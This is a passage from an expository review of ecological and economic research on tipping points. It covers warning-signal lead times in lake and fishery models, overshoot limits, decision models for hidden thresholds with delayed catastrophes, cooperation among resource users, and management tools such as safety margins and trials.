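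Confirming a warning also takes time. A manager who waits for a second alarm before asking farmers to change anything will act on fewer false alarms, but will have less time left when the alarm is real.

### A fishery with a fast driver and a slow one

In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) tested whether warning signals come early enough to prevent a shift. In their simulated lake, large predatory fish eat small fish, and the small fish eat the predators' young. While adult predators are plentiful, they keep the small fish scarce and their own young survive. If the adults become scarce, the small fish multiply and eat so many of the young that the predators cannot recover. According to *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, the model was developed from a series of whole-lake experiments.

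Angling and shoreline development can each tip the lake into a different regime. Anglers catch the adult predators, and people who build houses on the shore remove trees that would otherwise fall into the shallows and shelter young fish. An agency can restrict angling quickly, but restoring the habitat is slow because new trees have to grow.

Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that cutting the catch as late as ten years into a shift caused by angling would still prevent a permanent change in the lake. If shoreline development was the cause, restoration had to begin at least 45 years before the shift started.

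The warning indicators rose strongly only once a shift had begun. For angling, this left some time if the agency acted almost immediately. For shoreline development, the warning came at least 45 years too late. Carpenter's answer in Devitt (2009), *Can nature's leading indicators presage environmental disaster?*, was "yes" if the intervention is swift and "no" if there are delays.

In the phosphorus model, too, the variance rose mostly near the threshold. Close to a threshold like the lake's, the square of the return rate is roughly proportional to the driver's remaining distance from the threshold. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) uses this relation. The variance therefore doubles only when a quarter of the distance remains and quadruples when a sixteenth remains. If a driver takes 48 years to reach the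 threshold at a steady pace, the variance doubles 12 years before the end and quadruples three years before it. Managers would see the increase later still, because they estimate the variance from a window of past readings.

Biggs and colleagues suggested that researchers define a critical level of an indicator at which managers should act, instead of looking for a rising trend. This could speed up detection, but researchers would first have to work out the right level for each kind of system, and no level would give early warning if the indicator barely changes until just before the shift. *Turning back from the brink*, a summary from Biggs's institute, the Stockholm Resilience Centre, advises against trial and error that waits for evidence of harm, which is a serious objection to passive adaptive management of slow drivers.

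### Phosphorus from pipes and from farms

Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, asked the same question about a lake, using a model of Lake Mendota that tracks phosphorus in the soil, the water and the sediment. They raised the phosphorus inflow until the lake turned green, either by increasing the discharge from a factory pipe or by adding more fertiliser to farmland. They then went back a number of years before the shift and reran the model with one of three responses:

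- *Fast:* managers begin at once and eliminate the phosphorus within two years.
- *Intermediate:* they begin after five years and take another ten to cut it by 90%.
- *Slow:* they begin after ten years and take another 50 to cut it by half.

For the factory pipe, even the slow response prevented the shift if managers had 30 years' warning. The response takes 60 years to complete, but a partial cut can be enough. A steady cut would have removed only about a fifth of the phosphorus after 30 years. "Time to change the driver" in the lead-time condition therefore means the time to change it enough to prevent the shift. For farm runoff, the fast response needed at least 35 years' warning and the slow one at least 70, because the soil kept leaking phosphorus.

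Contamin and Ellison also tested how early six indicators could give a warning. They scored each by its percentage of premature alarms plus five times its percentage of late ones. The best two indicators kept this score below 30% up to 40 years ahead for the pipe, but only up to five years ahead for the farms. Farm runoff varies with the weather, so increasing runoff adds random variation that hides the signal. The indicators therefore gave enough warning for the pipe, which managers could control quickly, but fell about 30 years short for the farms.

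These results are somewhat more encouraging than those for the fishery, but they depend on favourable conditions. Contamin and Ellison set each indicator's sensitivity to minimise its errors in the simulated lake, whereas a manager would have to set it beforehand. They also dated the shift to when phosphorus in the water reached a certain level. This happens after the inflow has passed its threshold, so some of the warning time may come after the threshold is crossed.

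Phosphorus from farm runoff and factory discharge adds up in the lake. Runoff is slow to change, so a manager who can't reduce it in time may be able to offset it by cutting the discharge. This works only while there is enough discharge left to cut. Acting too late to prevent the shift still has some value, since the simulated lake recovered sooner when managers intervened earlier.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

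Angling could stop ten years into the shift because, as in the phosphorus model, the early stages are slow enough for managers to reverse a brief overshoot. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber derived a condition for a safe overshoot:

d × R × t² ≤ 16

Here R is how far the driver exceeds the threshold at its peak, and t is how long it stays above the threshold. The constant d measures how fast the system reacts and equals the squared return rate divided by the driver's distance from the threshold, both measured just before the crossing. Because t is squared, doubling the time past the threshold cuts the tolerable peak to a quarter of its height above the threshold. The formula is an approximation for a driver that changes slowly and follows a smooth arc over the threshold.

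For the lake model with b = 0.52, d is about 2.1. If the inflow peaks at 0.08, it exceeds the threshold by about 0.0065 and can stay above it for up to about 34 time units without turning the lake green. If the inflow peaks at 0.10, it exceeds the threshold by about four times as much, and the limit falls to about 17 time units.

Bringing a driver back to just below its threshold is not always enough. After an overshoot that peaks at 0.10 and lasts 17 units, the phosphorus in the water is still about 0.63 when the inflow has fallen to 0.05. At that inflow, a lake with more than 0.58 turns green, so stopping the cuts there would not save it. If managers continued to 0.03, the lake would clear, because the limit at that inflow is 0.75.

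Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied the idea to simple models of parts of the climate. They assumed that the Atlantic current that warms Europe collapses if global warming stays above 4°C. In one run, warming exceeded this threshold by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, and the current collapsed. In another, warming exceeded the threshold by 2°C but settled within 1,150 years, and the current weakened sharply but recovered.

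Systems that respond faster leave much less time to act. In the same study, the ice cap and the Atlantic current could survive centuries past their thresholds, but the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon only decades or years. When warming peaked at 5°C and returned to 1.5°C within 120 years, the ice cap survived but the forest died back. When warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to return, the ice cap melted, but the forest survived because warming never reached its threshold.

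Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that such rapid cooling may be impossible with available technology. The speed at which people can reduce the driver thus limits both an overshoot and the response to a warning. The researchers also chose the thresholds from the middle of published ranges, and most of their models have a single variable.

Managers can use the formula as a safety rule only if they know where the threshold is, since both R and d depend on it. Researchers can estimate the return rate from autocorrelation, but without the threshold they can't use it to calculate a limit on the overshoot. The formula also leaves out noise-induced tipping. When the threshold is unknown, the theory gives managers a good reason to reverse course quickly if they suspect they have crossed it, but no way to calculate how long they can safely wait.

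In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Peter Cox, who co-wrote the study it covers, said that slowing and reversing warming always has value because an overshoot need not be permanent. Another scientist, Lade, worried that people could misread the results as permission to wait a century or more.

### Slow shifts that nobody notices

In a slow system, the early stages of a shift can last for decades. In an illustration by Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, two systems have the same 2°C threshold, and warming passes it after 50 years. The fast system tips almost at once, while the slow one stays near its original state until about year 100. The extra decades give people a chance to reverse course, but such a slow shift is easy to miss or deny. The hardest task may therefore be persuading enough people to give something up while nothing seems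 wrong.

*The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* (2020) describes a lake's regime shift as a "slippery slope" that people can manage and even reverse. It simulates how both people and the lake respond. In the simulation, delays in making and carrying out policy strongly affected how long the lake took to recover.

Slowness helps with some of the four delays more than others. If the model lake changed ten times as slowly, it could spend ten times as long past its threshold, and a government that takes five years to decide would use a much smaller share of that time. But van der Bolt and colleagues found that slower systems also need longer records. Detecting the signal in the slower lake would take about ten times as long, which would use the same share of the available time as before. Managers of slow systems therefore have more to gain from measuring the driver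 and understanding the mechanism than from waiting for a statistical signal.

### When one shift causes another

A system can also shift because another has shifted. Suppose an upper lake traps phosphorus that would otherwise flow into a lower one. For decades, farm runoff pushes the upper lake towards its threshold, while the phosphorus inflow to the lower lake stays at 0.03. The lower lake recovers from storms as quickly as ever, and monitoring correctly shows no loss of resilience there. Then the upper lake turns green over three years, and phosphorus from its mud raises the lower lake's inflow to 0.10. The lower lake begins to lose resilience only during those three years, which leaves too little time even for the seven-year response in the sewage plant example.

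In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of systems in which a slow "upstream" system drives a faster "downstream" one. In some cases, a warning was possible for the upstream system but not for the downstream one. When the downstream system tipped while the upstream one was still changing, any warning typically gave only about as much time as the upstream shift took, however slowly the original driver had been rising.

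They argue that a skilful warning requires a driver that changes slowly compared with the system, little noise, and a reliable estimate of the system's stability. The trend in stability must also continue long enough to extrapolate. A cascade violates this last requirement because the downstream system's past contains no trace of the change that is about to hit it, so more years of downstream data would not help. The useful warning comes from the upstream system, and only a manager who knows the two are connected would recognise it as a warning for both.

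Links between systems also make overshoots riskier. Ritchie and colleagues considered each part of the climate separately and noted that these links could lower the overall threshold. In their larger overshoot, the Atlantic current eventually recovered, but a faster system that depends on it might tip while the current was weak.

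## Choosing how far to go when a crossing shows up late

Managers who expect no usable warning still have to decide how much pressure to allow. Economists treat this as a trade-off in which each extra unit of pressure brings some benefit, such as better harvests from fertilised fields, and some chance of crossing the threshold. Most of their models have assumed that everyone would notice a crossing immediately. This assumption makes the problem much easier, but it is wrong for a lake that takes years to turn green or an ice sheet that takes centuries to melt.

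### When everyone sees the crossing

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 on a scale of accumulated pressure. Economists call this pressure the *stock*, and it might be phosphorus in a lake or carbon dioxide in the air. The stock has reached 40 with no sign of a shift. If a crossing would have been visible by now, the threshold must lie above 40. This removes the part of the manager's prior below 40 and leaves the shape of the rest unchanged, so the threshold is now equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 100.

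The chance that the next unit crosses the threshold is 1 in 60. If the stock reaches 60 safely, the chance for the next unit is 1 in 40, and at 80 it is 1 in 20. The risk rises because each safe increase rules out the levels already passed, leaving fewer places where the threshold could be.

*The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024) describes how economists have used this kind of learning since Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel studied it in the 1990s. Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger later built it into a model of the economy and the climate. In their model, the chance of crossing the threshold in a given year is that year's warming divided by the distance left to the highest temperature at which the threshold could lie. The best carbon tax then grows faster than the economy.

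Reyer Gerlagh and Matti Liski assumed instead that either there is no danger or the chance of a shift is the same every year. Each year without a shift then makes it less likely that the danger exists, and the best tax grows more slowly than the economy. The two pairs of economists disagree about what a year without a shift rules out, and the temperature record alone is not enough to resolve the disagreement.

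To see where a manager should stop, suppose (these numbers are invented) that each extra unit of stock, held permanently, is worth 2 when the stock is empty and steadily less as it grows, down to nothing at 100. A crossing costs 10 plus half the stock. The manager should stop where the value of one more unit equals the chance that it crosses the threshold times the cost of crossing. For a stock of Q, this means

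(100 − Q)/50 = (10 + Q/2)/(100 − Q)

which gives Q ≈ 56. A manager who starts at 40 should therefore go up to 56. But a manager who inherits a stock of 60, with no shift so far, should stay at 60. Going higher isn't worth the risk, and going lower would give up benefits without making anything safer, because 60 has already proved safe. The same holds for any inherited stock between 56 and 100.

Tsur and Zemel found that these problems generally have a range in which the best policy is to stay put. Two managers with identical lakes and values can therefore be right to settle at different levels, because one had a predecessor who took more risk and was lucky.

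Weather can also test the threshold. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) studies a resource whose reserves fluctuate randomly while people draw on them. The manager risks crossing the threshold, and learns more about where it lies, only when reserves fall to a new record low. If the system survives a severe drought, the manager can therefore safely draw reserves down to that drought's low point later.

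Rogers (2013), in *Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations*, asked how much a manager should give up to learn. In simulations of a shallow lake, a manager who counted the value of information generally accepted a greater risk of crossing the threshold, under every prior that Rogers tried. The result is correct about the best policy on average, but it offers little reassurance to people who have only one lake. In Carpenter's simulations, described earlier, the manager learned most from experiments in the runs where the experiments turned the lake green.

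### Why small steps give no protection

Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, showed that a cautious manager gains nothing by moving up in small steps and checking after each one if each step reveals only "safe" or "crossed" and a crossing is equally disastrous however small the overshoot.

A manager who moves from 40 to 60 in a single step avoids the threshold with a probability of 40/60, or two in three. In two steps, the probability is 50/60 of reaching 50 safely and then 40/50 of reaching 60, which again multiply to 40/60. Twenty steps of one unit give the same result. Reaching 50 safely does not show how near the threshold is. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon. Someone who has blown up many balloons knows roughly what size is safe, but not when this one will burst.

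Moving to a given level in small steps carries the same total risk as moving there in one step, and it postpones the benefits. Diekert's manager therefore chooses a final level first, and either goes there in one step or doesn't move at all.

The size of the step depends on the level the manager already knows is safe. In Diekert's numerical example, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, and next year's benefits count for 80% of this year's. A manager with no safe level to fall back on should go to 42. One who knows that 20 is safe should go to 40, and one who knows that 39 is safe should stay there, because that manager has the most to lose and the least to gain.

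This is awkward for adaptive management, whose founders wanted mistakes small enough to survive, because a small step across an irreversible threshold is not a small mistake. Small steps become useful again when one of Diekert's conditions fails. If the damage rises steeply with the overshoot, it is better to advance gradually and stop just past the threshold. This is one of two reasons why learning is gradual in Lemoine and Traeger's climate model. The other is that an economy cannot replace its power stations quickly.

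Small steps would also help if the manager could detect signs of how close the system is to the threshold, such as slower recovery from storms. Diekert left that case to future work, and the poor record of warning signals suggests that small steps would often help only slightly. In either case, the manager has to see the result of one step before taking the next.

### When the crossing stays hidden

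Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, dropped the assumption that a crossing shows at once. In their model, the manager can raise or lower the stock, and passing a hidden threshold triggers a catastrophe that occurs after a random delay. The manager sees the catastrophe but never the trigger. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating out over thinning ice, which may hold for a while after the first crack. A skater who turns back in that time will be nearer the shore when the ice breaks.

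They assume that a pending catastrophe has the same chance of occurring each year, however long it has been pending. If the mean delay is five years, a share e^(−t/5) of triggered catastrophes is still pending after t years, which is 82% after one year, 37% after five and 14% after ten.

The central quantity is the *legacy*, the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe that has not yet shown itself. Suppose the manager knows that 40 is safe, perhaps because the stock stood there for a century. The stock is now 60, and there has been no catastrophe. Before the manager counts the silence as evidence, the chance that the threshold lies between 40 and 60 is 20/60, or one in three. Bayes' rule then gives

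legacy = (1/3 × share still pending) / (1/3 × share still pending + 2/3)

If the stock jumped from 40 to 60 today, all the triggered catastrophes would still be pending, and the legacy is 33%. If it jumped five years ago, 37% would still be pending, and the legacy is 16%. If it rose steadily over the past five years, it passed the lower levels early and the higher ones recently, so an average of 63% would still be pending, and the legacy is 24%.

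In all three cases, the manager has the same stock and prior and has seen no sign of a crossing. A manager who ignored the delay would conclude each time that 60 is safe.

If the stock then stays at 60, the legacy falls to about 6% ten years after a jump and takes nearly 20 years to fall below 1%. If the stock keeps rising instead, a long quiet period can mislead a manager in another way, because new risks accumulate faster than years without a catastrophe can rule out the old ones. After ten years of steady growth from 40 to 80 with no catastrophe, the legacy is 46%.

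Delay also makes it slow to test each step before taking the next. Suppose the manager goes from 40 to 60 in four steps of five units, and after each step waits until the legacy has fallen to about 1%. Each wait takes 11 to 13 years, so the whole climb takes about 47 years. The chance of triggering the catastrophe during the climb is still up to one in three. Waiting only lets the manager stop sooner after a step that triggers it.

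All these figures depend on the assumed delay. If the catastrophe has a constant yearly chance of arriving once triggered, with a mean delay of 50 years, five quiet years after a jump reduce the legacy only from 33% to 31%. If every delay lasted exactly five years, the legacy would stay at 33% until the fifth anniversary of the jump and then drop to zero. Managers have seldom seen enough catastrophes of the same kind to tell which pattern applies. Liski and Salanié chose the constant yearly chance because it keeps the mathematics tractable.

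### Going further or pulling back

Earlier economists had mostly worked at one of two extremes. Some gave the catastrophe a certain chance of striking each year at any given stock, which amounts to assuming that it is already on its way, or a legacy of 100%. Others, like Tsur and Zemel, assumed that a crossing shows at once, or a legacy of zero. Liski and Salanié define a reference level for each extreme:

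- *QE* is the level at which further increases stop being worthwhile if the manager knows that nothing has been triggered.
- *QD* is the level to aim for if the manager knows that the catastrophe is coming.

In between, raising the stock has two possible costs. It may trigger a catastrophe, or it may worsen one that is already pending. When the best policy is to raise the stock and then hold it, the manager should stop where

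value of one more unit = 0.8 × [(1 − legacy) × chance of crossing × damage + legacy × extra damage per unit]

The factor 0.8 reflects the delay. With a mean delay of five years and a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss triggered today counts for 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8 of an immediate one.

This example uses the invented benefits from before with two kinds of damage. *Mild* damage is 10 plus half the stock, as before. *Steep* damage is twice the stock when the catastrophe occurs, so a lower stock would reduce it considerably. With mild damage, QE is 60 and QD is 80. Delay alone raises the stopping level from 56 to 60, because later losses count for less. With steep damage, QE is 42 and QD is 20.

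The table gives the best stock to hold now for a manager at 60 who can change the stock at once.

| How the stock reached 60 | Legacy | Best stock, mild damage | Best stock, steep damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump today | 33% | 64 | 43 |
| Steady rise over five years | 24% | 63 | 51 |
| Jump five years ago | 16% | 62 | 60 |
| Manager knows that 60 is safe | 0% | 60 | 60 |

When damage is mild, a higher legacy justifies going further. The next unit cannot trigger a catastrophe that is already pending, and holding back would do little to soften it, so the manager may as well take the benefits until it arrives. A higher legacy justifies pulling back if damage is steep. In that case, after a jump today, the manager cuts the stock to 43. If no catastrophe comes, the legacy fades and the manager lets the stock rise again, reaching 60 after about four and a half years.

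Liski and Salanié's two theorems generalise these columns. The first applies when QE is below QD and the stock starts below both. The stock then never falls on the best path, and it ends between the two levels, higher if the legacy is higher when the manager stops. The second applies when QE is above QD, and it assumes that the best path stops below the level at which catastrophe is certain. The stock may fall at first, but its final level doesn't depend on the legacy. If the stock has already been above QE, it ends at its previous maximum. Otherwise it ends at QE, so the manager may let it fall, wait and then raise it to untried levels.

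Diekert also considered delay and found that the rule of one step or none still holds. The two results are compatible because a crossing in Diekert's model destroys everything, whatever the stock is at the time, so retreating gains nothing.

Liski and Salanié apply their theorems to a pandemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. In one simulation, the planner gives great weight to economic output. Infections start at 32, QE is 50 and QD is 110. If there were no risk of collapse, the planner would let infections rise to 300. Instead, the planner lets them grow as fast as possible and then holds them at a level between 50 and 110, which is higher if the initial legacy was higher.

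In another simulation the planner gives more weight to deaths, and infections start at 230. Any legacy above zero justifies a complete lockdown, which lasts longer if the legacy is higher. Infections then climb back to 230 as the planner becomes convinced that no collapse is coming.

The same split appears in a simple model of a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people may emit. If cutting emissions now would do little to reduce the damage from a pending catastrophe, a higher legacy justifies a larger budget. Above a critical legacy, the best budget is unlimited, and the planner is certain to trigger the catastrophe. If cutting emissions would reduce the damage enough, a planner with a high legacy from heavy past emissions should first remove carbon and later return to the old total.

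The fatalistic result follows from its assumptions, but it would be dangerous as practical advice because anyone who profits from the pressure has a reason to argue that it is too late to stop. That argument also needs more than a high legacy, because it fails if a lower stock would reduce the damage. In the table, a manager with a legacy of 33% should hold either 64 or 43, depending only on the kind of damage. Learning which kind applies is worth much more here than a better estimate of the legacy. Managers can often study this without approaching the threshold, for instance by asking how many patients hospitals could still treat after a collapse.

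Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden's Covid-19 policy was lenient while Finland's and Norway's were strict, although the three countries have similar values and hospitals. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that nobody could really contain the virus and that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. This explanation works only under the first theorem, because under the second a higher legacy would have made Sweden stricter. The comparison is also at best an illustration, because believing that a virus will spread anyway is different from believing that the health system has already begun to collapse.

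### When nobody can lower the stock

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, studied a similar problem in which the stock is the running total of everything people have done. The stock can never shrink, so the manager chooses only how fast it grows. Once it passes the hidden threshold, a catastrophe becomes possible, with a constant chance of striking per unit of time. If it strikes, all further benefits end.

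Three effects influence how far the manager goes. The *irreversibility effect* favors going slowly while the threshold may still lie ahead, because every action brings the crossing closer and can't be undone. The *pseudo-learning effect* makes the manager more cautious after surviving for a while, because survival suggests that the threshold has not been crossed and there is still something to protect. The *end-of-support effect* makes the manager less cautious. As the stock nears the highest level at which the threshold could lie, the manager becomes almost certain of having crossed it and has little reason to hold back.

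In their numerical example, the threshold is either at 0, in which case the manager has already passed it, or at 10. A manager who didn't care about the future would always act at a rate of 2. If the manager knows the threshold is at 10, the best rate starts at 0.59 and declines. If the manager thinks there is a 90% chance it is at 0, the best rate starts at 1.85, because there is probably nothing left to save.

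A pending catastrophe would strike after one unit of time on average, so the manager soon learns from survival. The chance that the threshold was at 0 falls from 90% to 50% after 2.2 units, and to about 6% after 5 units. The manager slows down as this chance falls, and from about 4.9 units onwards acts more cautiously than a manager who knew all along that the threshold was at 10. The early rush still has a drawback, because the stock reaches 10 after 18.3 units instead of 24.7. The end-of-support effect raises the last action before the threshold by only about five parts in a million in this example.

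Here survival makes the manager more careful, whereas the simulated lake manager described earlier took quiet years as a reason to pollute more. They respond differently because Guillouet and Martimort's manager is certain that a threshold exists and is unsure only whether it has already been crossed. The lake manager was comparing two models, neither of which had a threshold, so quiet years could only favour the more reassuring one.

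Guillouet and Martimort also analyzed the case where a crossing shows at once. The end-of-support effect disappears, because a manager who has seen no crossing knows that the threshold still lies ahead. Real learning replaces pseudo-learning and also encourages restraint, because acting faster makes the manager more likely to discover bad news.

Their model resembles Liski and Salanié's mild-damage case. In both, holding back cannot reduce the damage, and a strong belief that it is too late justifies going faster. The legacy matters in both models because a manager who reached the current stock through an early burst and a long pause has learned much more from surviving than one who reached the same stock at the same time through a recent surge.

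### Several users of one resource

So far a single manager has weighed all the benefits against all the risks. When several people use a resource, each keeps the benefit of using more, but they all share the risk. Diekert's main example is an underground reservoir of fresh water. The users know that their current total use is safe, but not how much more they can pump before saltwater seeps in and ruins the supply for good.

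Suppose that a total use of 30 is safe in the earlier numerical example, where the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100. If the users acted together, they would raise the total to 39 and have an 87% chance of keeping the reservoir. If five users each decide for themselves, they raise it to about 63, and the chance falls to 54%. Ten users deciding separately raise it to about 92, and the chance falls to 12%. Diekert calls the outcome of these separate decisions the *cautious* equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because nobody gains by deviating from it alone. There is always an aggressive equilibrium too, in which everyone pumps as much as possible because they expect the others to do so.

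Diekert nevertheless thinks the threshold helps users cooperate. If they already know that a total of 64 is safe, even ten users can keep to it without a treaty, because anyone who pumped more would risk their own share of a valuable supply. If they gamble and survive, they can keep to the new level too. Many shared resources without a threshold lack this protection.

It does require a level that everyone knows to be safe. If saltwater takes years to appear, the users' present total may already have caused a crossing that hasn't shown up, and they may disagree about how likely that is. Diekert's analysis of delay doesn't address such disagreement, which would probably make it harder for them to agree on a common limit.

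The users can also keep their starting position, whereas in climate policy, countries are on course to cross a possible threshold and have to pay to avoid it. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, found that treaties can easily coordinate countries if the countries know where the threshold is and the benefits of avoiding it are high relative to the costs. This holds even when they are uncertain how bad the catastrophe would be, but coordination typically collapses when they are uncertain where the threshold is.

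An invented example shows why. Ten towns pollute a lake, and each town pays 1 for every unit of phosphorus it cuts. If the lake turns green, each town loses 30. Suppose everyone knows that saving the lake takes a total cut of 100 units, and each town has agreed to cut 10. A town that cuts only 9 saves 1 but loses 30, so every town keeps its promise.

Now suppose the necessary cut could be anything from 50 to 150 units. Each unit within that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 3 to the ten towns together but only 0.30 to the town that pays for it. Every town therefore does better by cutting less, whatever the others do, and the lake turns green even though saving it would have been worth the cost to all of them.

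In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory in the laboratory with groups of players who could contribute money to avoid a shared loss. When the players knew the threshold, the great majority of groups contributed enough. When they knew only a range, most groups contributed so little that they were certain to suffer the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

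*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) reports a second experiment, in which Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Their theory predicted that players would cooperate when the range was narrower than a certain width and fail to cooperate when it was wider, and the players' behaviour changed sharply around that width. In the example of the ten towns, the threshold is a range of 30 units, where one unit reduces a town's expected loss by exactly what it costs. Research that narrowed the range from 40 units to 20 could therefore save the lake, while narrowing it from 100 to 40 would not change what the towns do.

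Other experiments had more mixed results. Li and colleagues report that cooperation was harder still when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was, but that early and credible commitments helped. In one of the other studies they review, written communication helped groups coordinate despite an uncertain threshold. In another, a fishing game with the threat of trade sanctions, uncertainty about the threshold made players more careful. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* adds that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. Most of these players were students risking modest sums, and the experimenters had told them that a threshold existed.

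Liski and Salanié also considered two countries that share a legacy. In most shared-resource problems, a country that commits to using less tempts the others to use more. In their example, however, one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop too, and sometimes the two reach the best outcome for both.

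## Managing a system without knowing where its threshold lies

Managers can use economists' rules for when to stop only if they have a value for every outcome. If they lack these values and expect no usable warning, they can still stay well away from the threshold, or make crossing it less likely or less harmful.

### Safety margins

A manager can set a safety margin with only a rough idea of where the threshold could be. Suppose surveys of similar lakes suggest a lake will turn green at about 10 tonnes of phosphorus a year, with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. (The lake figures in this section are invented.) If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, a manager who accepts a 5% chance of crossing the threshold should allow 10 − 1.645 × 2, or about 6.7 tonnes a year, and one who accepts only a 1% chance should allow about 5.3.

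The margin needs to be wider when the weather varies. If the runoff varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 tonne, the wettest year in 30 will bring about 2 tonnes more than the average. If one such year is enough to turn the lake green, the average has to stay below about 4.6 tonnes to keep the risk at 5% over the 30 years.

Farmers pay for the safety margin every year, even if the threshold is really 14 tonnes. The margin can also become too small if the threshold falls. If phosphorus building up in the mud lowers the expected threshold from 10 tonnes to 7, the chance that a limit of 6.7 tonnes exceeds the threshold rises from 5% to 44%.

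The Oldenburg group warned that a limit can also make people feel safe below it. Ian Donohue, a member of the group, told the magazine Rural 21 that researchers should therefore abandon the idea of safe operating spaces. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) compares policies that maximise economic welfare, are sustainable, or stay within a safe operating space. In its model, meeting one of these aims, including staying within the safe operating space, did not guarantee meeting the others.

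### Trials in separable parts

Managers can leave a smaller margin if they learn more about the threshold somewhere less valuable. *Scientific Adaptive Management*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, suggests treating the bays of a lake as separate experiments. *Understanding, Predicting, and Managing Regime Shifts in Lakes* adds islands and small watersheds, where people can contain and reverse the effects of a trial.

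A few trials can provide most of the benefit. Suppose the typical threshold for lakes of this kind is uncertain by 1.7 tonnes and individual lakes differ from it by about 1 tonne, which gives a combined standard deviation of 2 tonnes. If managers push four similar lakes over their thresholds and find that those thresholds average 10 tonnes, the load with a 5% chance of exceeding the original lake's threshold rises from 6.7 tonnes to about 8.2. Pushing a hundred lakes over would raise it only to 8.3, because the original lake could still differ from the typical one.

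*Facing the Brink without Crossing It* (Strange, 2007) describes a trial on the Great Barrier Reef. Dave Bellwood and colleagues put large cages over sections of reef to mimic overfishing by keeping grazing fish out, and seaweed took over. When they removed the cages a few years later, dozens of species of plant-eating fish pecked at the weed without noticeably reducing it. Batfish then halved the weed within five days and cleared it in eight weeks, although they are fairly rare and biologists had thought they ate only plankton and invertebrates.

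The trial damaged only a few patches, and it showed that the fish that normally prevent this shift could not reverse it. But the batfish that did reverse it came from outside the patches. If people had overfished the whole reef, there might have been none left. A small trial can therefore make a shift look easier to reverse than it would be at full scale.

Bays also exchange water, so they are not fully separate, and some effects appear only in a whole population, as Walters argued about salmon. Timing is hard to scale up too. *Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems* found that larger systems shift faster than their size would suggest. A manager who timed a collapse in one bay and scaled it up in proportion to the lake's area would overestimate how long the lake would take to collapse.

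### Spare capacity and diversity

General resilience is the ability to absorb shocks that nobody has specified in advance. The batfish gave the reef some of this resilience, though nobody knew it beforehand. Caribbean reefs had fewer kinds of grazer in reserve. According to Strange, fertiliser and other nutrients fed the algae there, but fish kept the algae under control until people overfished. Sea urchins then did the grazing until disease struck them and seaweed took over. The region lost 80% of its hard corals in 30 years. While the urchins were healthy, there was little sign that the reefs had nothing else left to control the algae.

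Global Tipping Points' *Governance Principles* (2023) recommends similar variety in human systems. A country can buy food from several places, ship it by several routes and keep some in granaries. It can do this without knowing where a threshold lies, but idle capacity is expensive, and organisations with overlapping duties may hinder one another.

The reserves also have to fail for different reasons. If a town has two water sources that each fail in 10% of years, both fail in 1% of years if the failures are independent, but in 10% if the same droughts cause them. Global Tipping Points warns that variety can shrink across a region if local projects copy one another. Managers may also neglect a reserve because they don't know it matters. When Strange wrote, batfish had no specific legal protection, and the mangroves where their young live were declining.

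### Barriers against spread

In the earlier example of two connected lakes, a channel that carried the upper lake's polluted outflow around the lower lake would protect the lower lake wherever the two thresholds were. The builders would have to know that the lakes were connected, pay for the channel and give up the diverted water. The channel would not help if the same farms were polluting both lakes directly.

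A barrier in the canal might have kept the sea lamprey out of Lake Michigan. But if Holling was right that the trout had already lost their resilience, something else would have caused their collapse. Barriers can also keep out help, such as the batfish that restored the caged reef or food imports after a bad harvest. Gates that close only in an emergency can avoid this problem, but people have to notice the emergency before it spreads.

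### Preparing for life after a shift

Managers can prepare by budgeting for a worse regime or by making recovery easier. ASU News' *Human rules may determine environmental 'tipping points'* puts spending on lamprey control in the Great Lakes at more than $17 million a year. In the Netherlands, managers who have reduced the nutrients in a green lake often help it clear with a one-time netting of about 80% of the fish. Scheffer told Strange that some of these lakes were still clear a decade later, though the treatment doesn't always work.

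Recovery may also depend on being ready for a rare opportunity. In dry parts of South America, tree seedlings die without the shade of adult trees, but an El Niño year can bring some regions up to ten times the usual rain. In central Chile, introduced rabbits and hares would eat the seedlings even in a wet year. Managers who had fences ready might bring back woodland in one wet spell. Such preparation costs much less than a permanent safety margin, but it is no use if the shift is irreversible.

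### Changing the threshold by changing behaviour

The threshold can depend on how people respond as a system changes. *Managing ecological thresholds in coupled environmental-human systems* (Horan, Fenichel and colleagues, 2011) models this for lakes invaded by rusty crayfish, which strip out the underwater plants that shelter sport fish. Smallmouth bass eat the crayfish, and anglers catch the bass.

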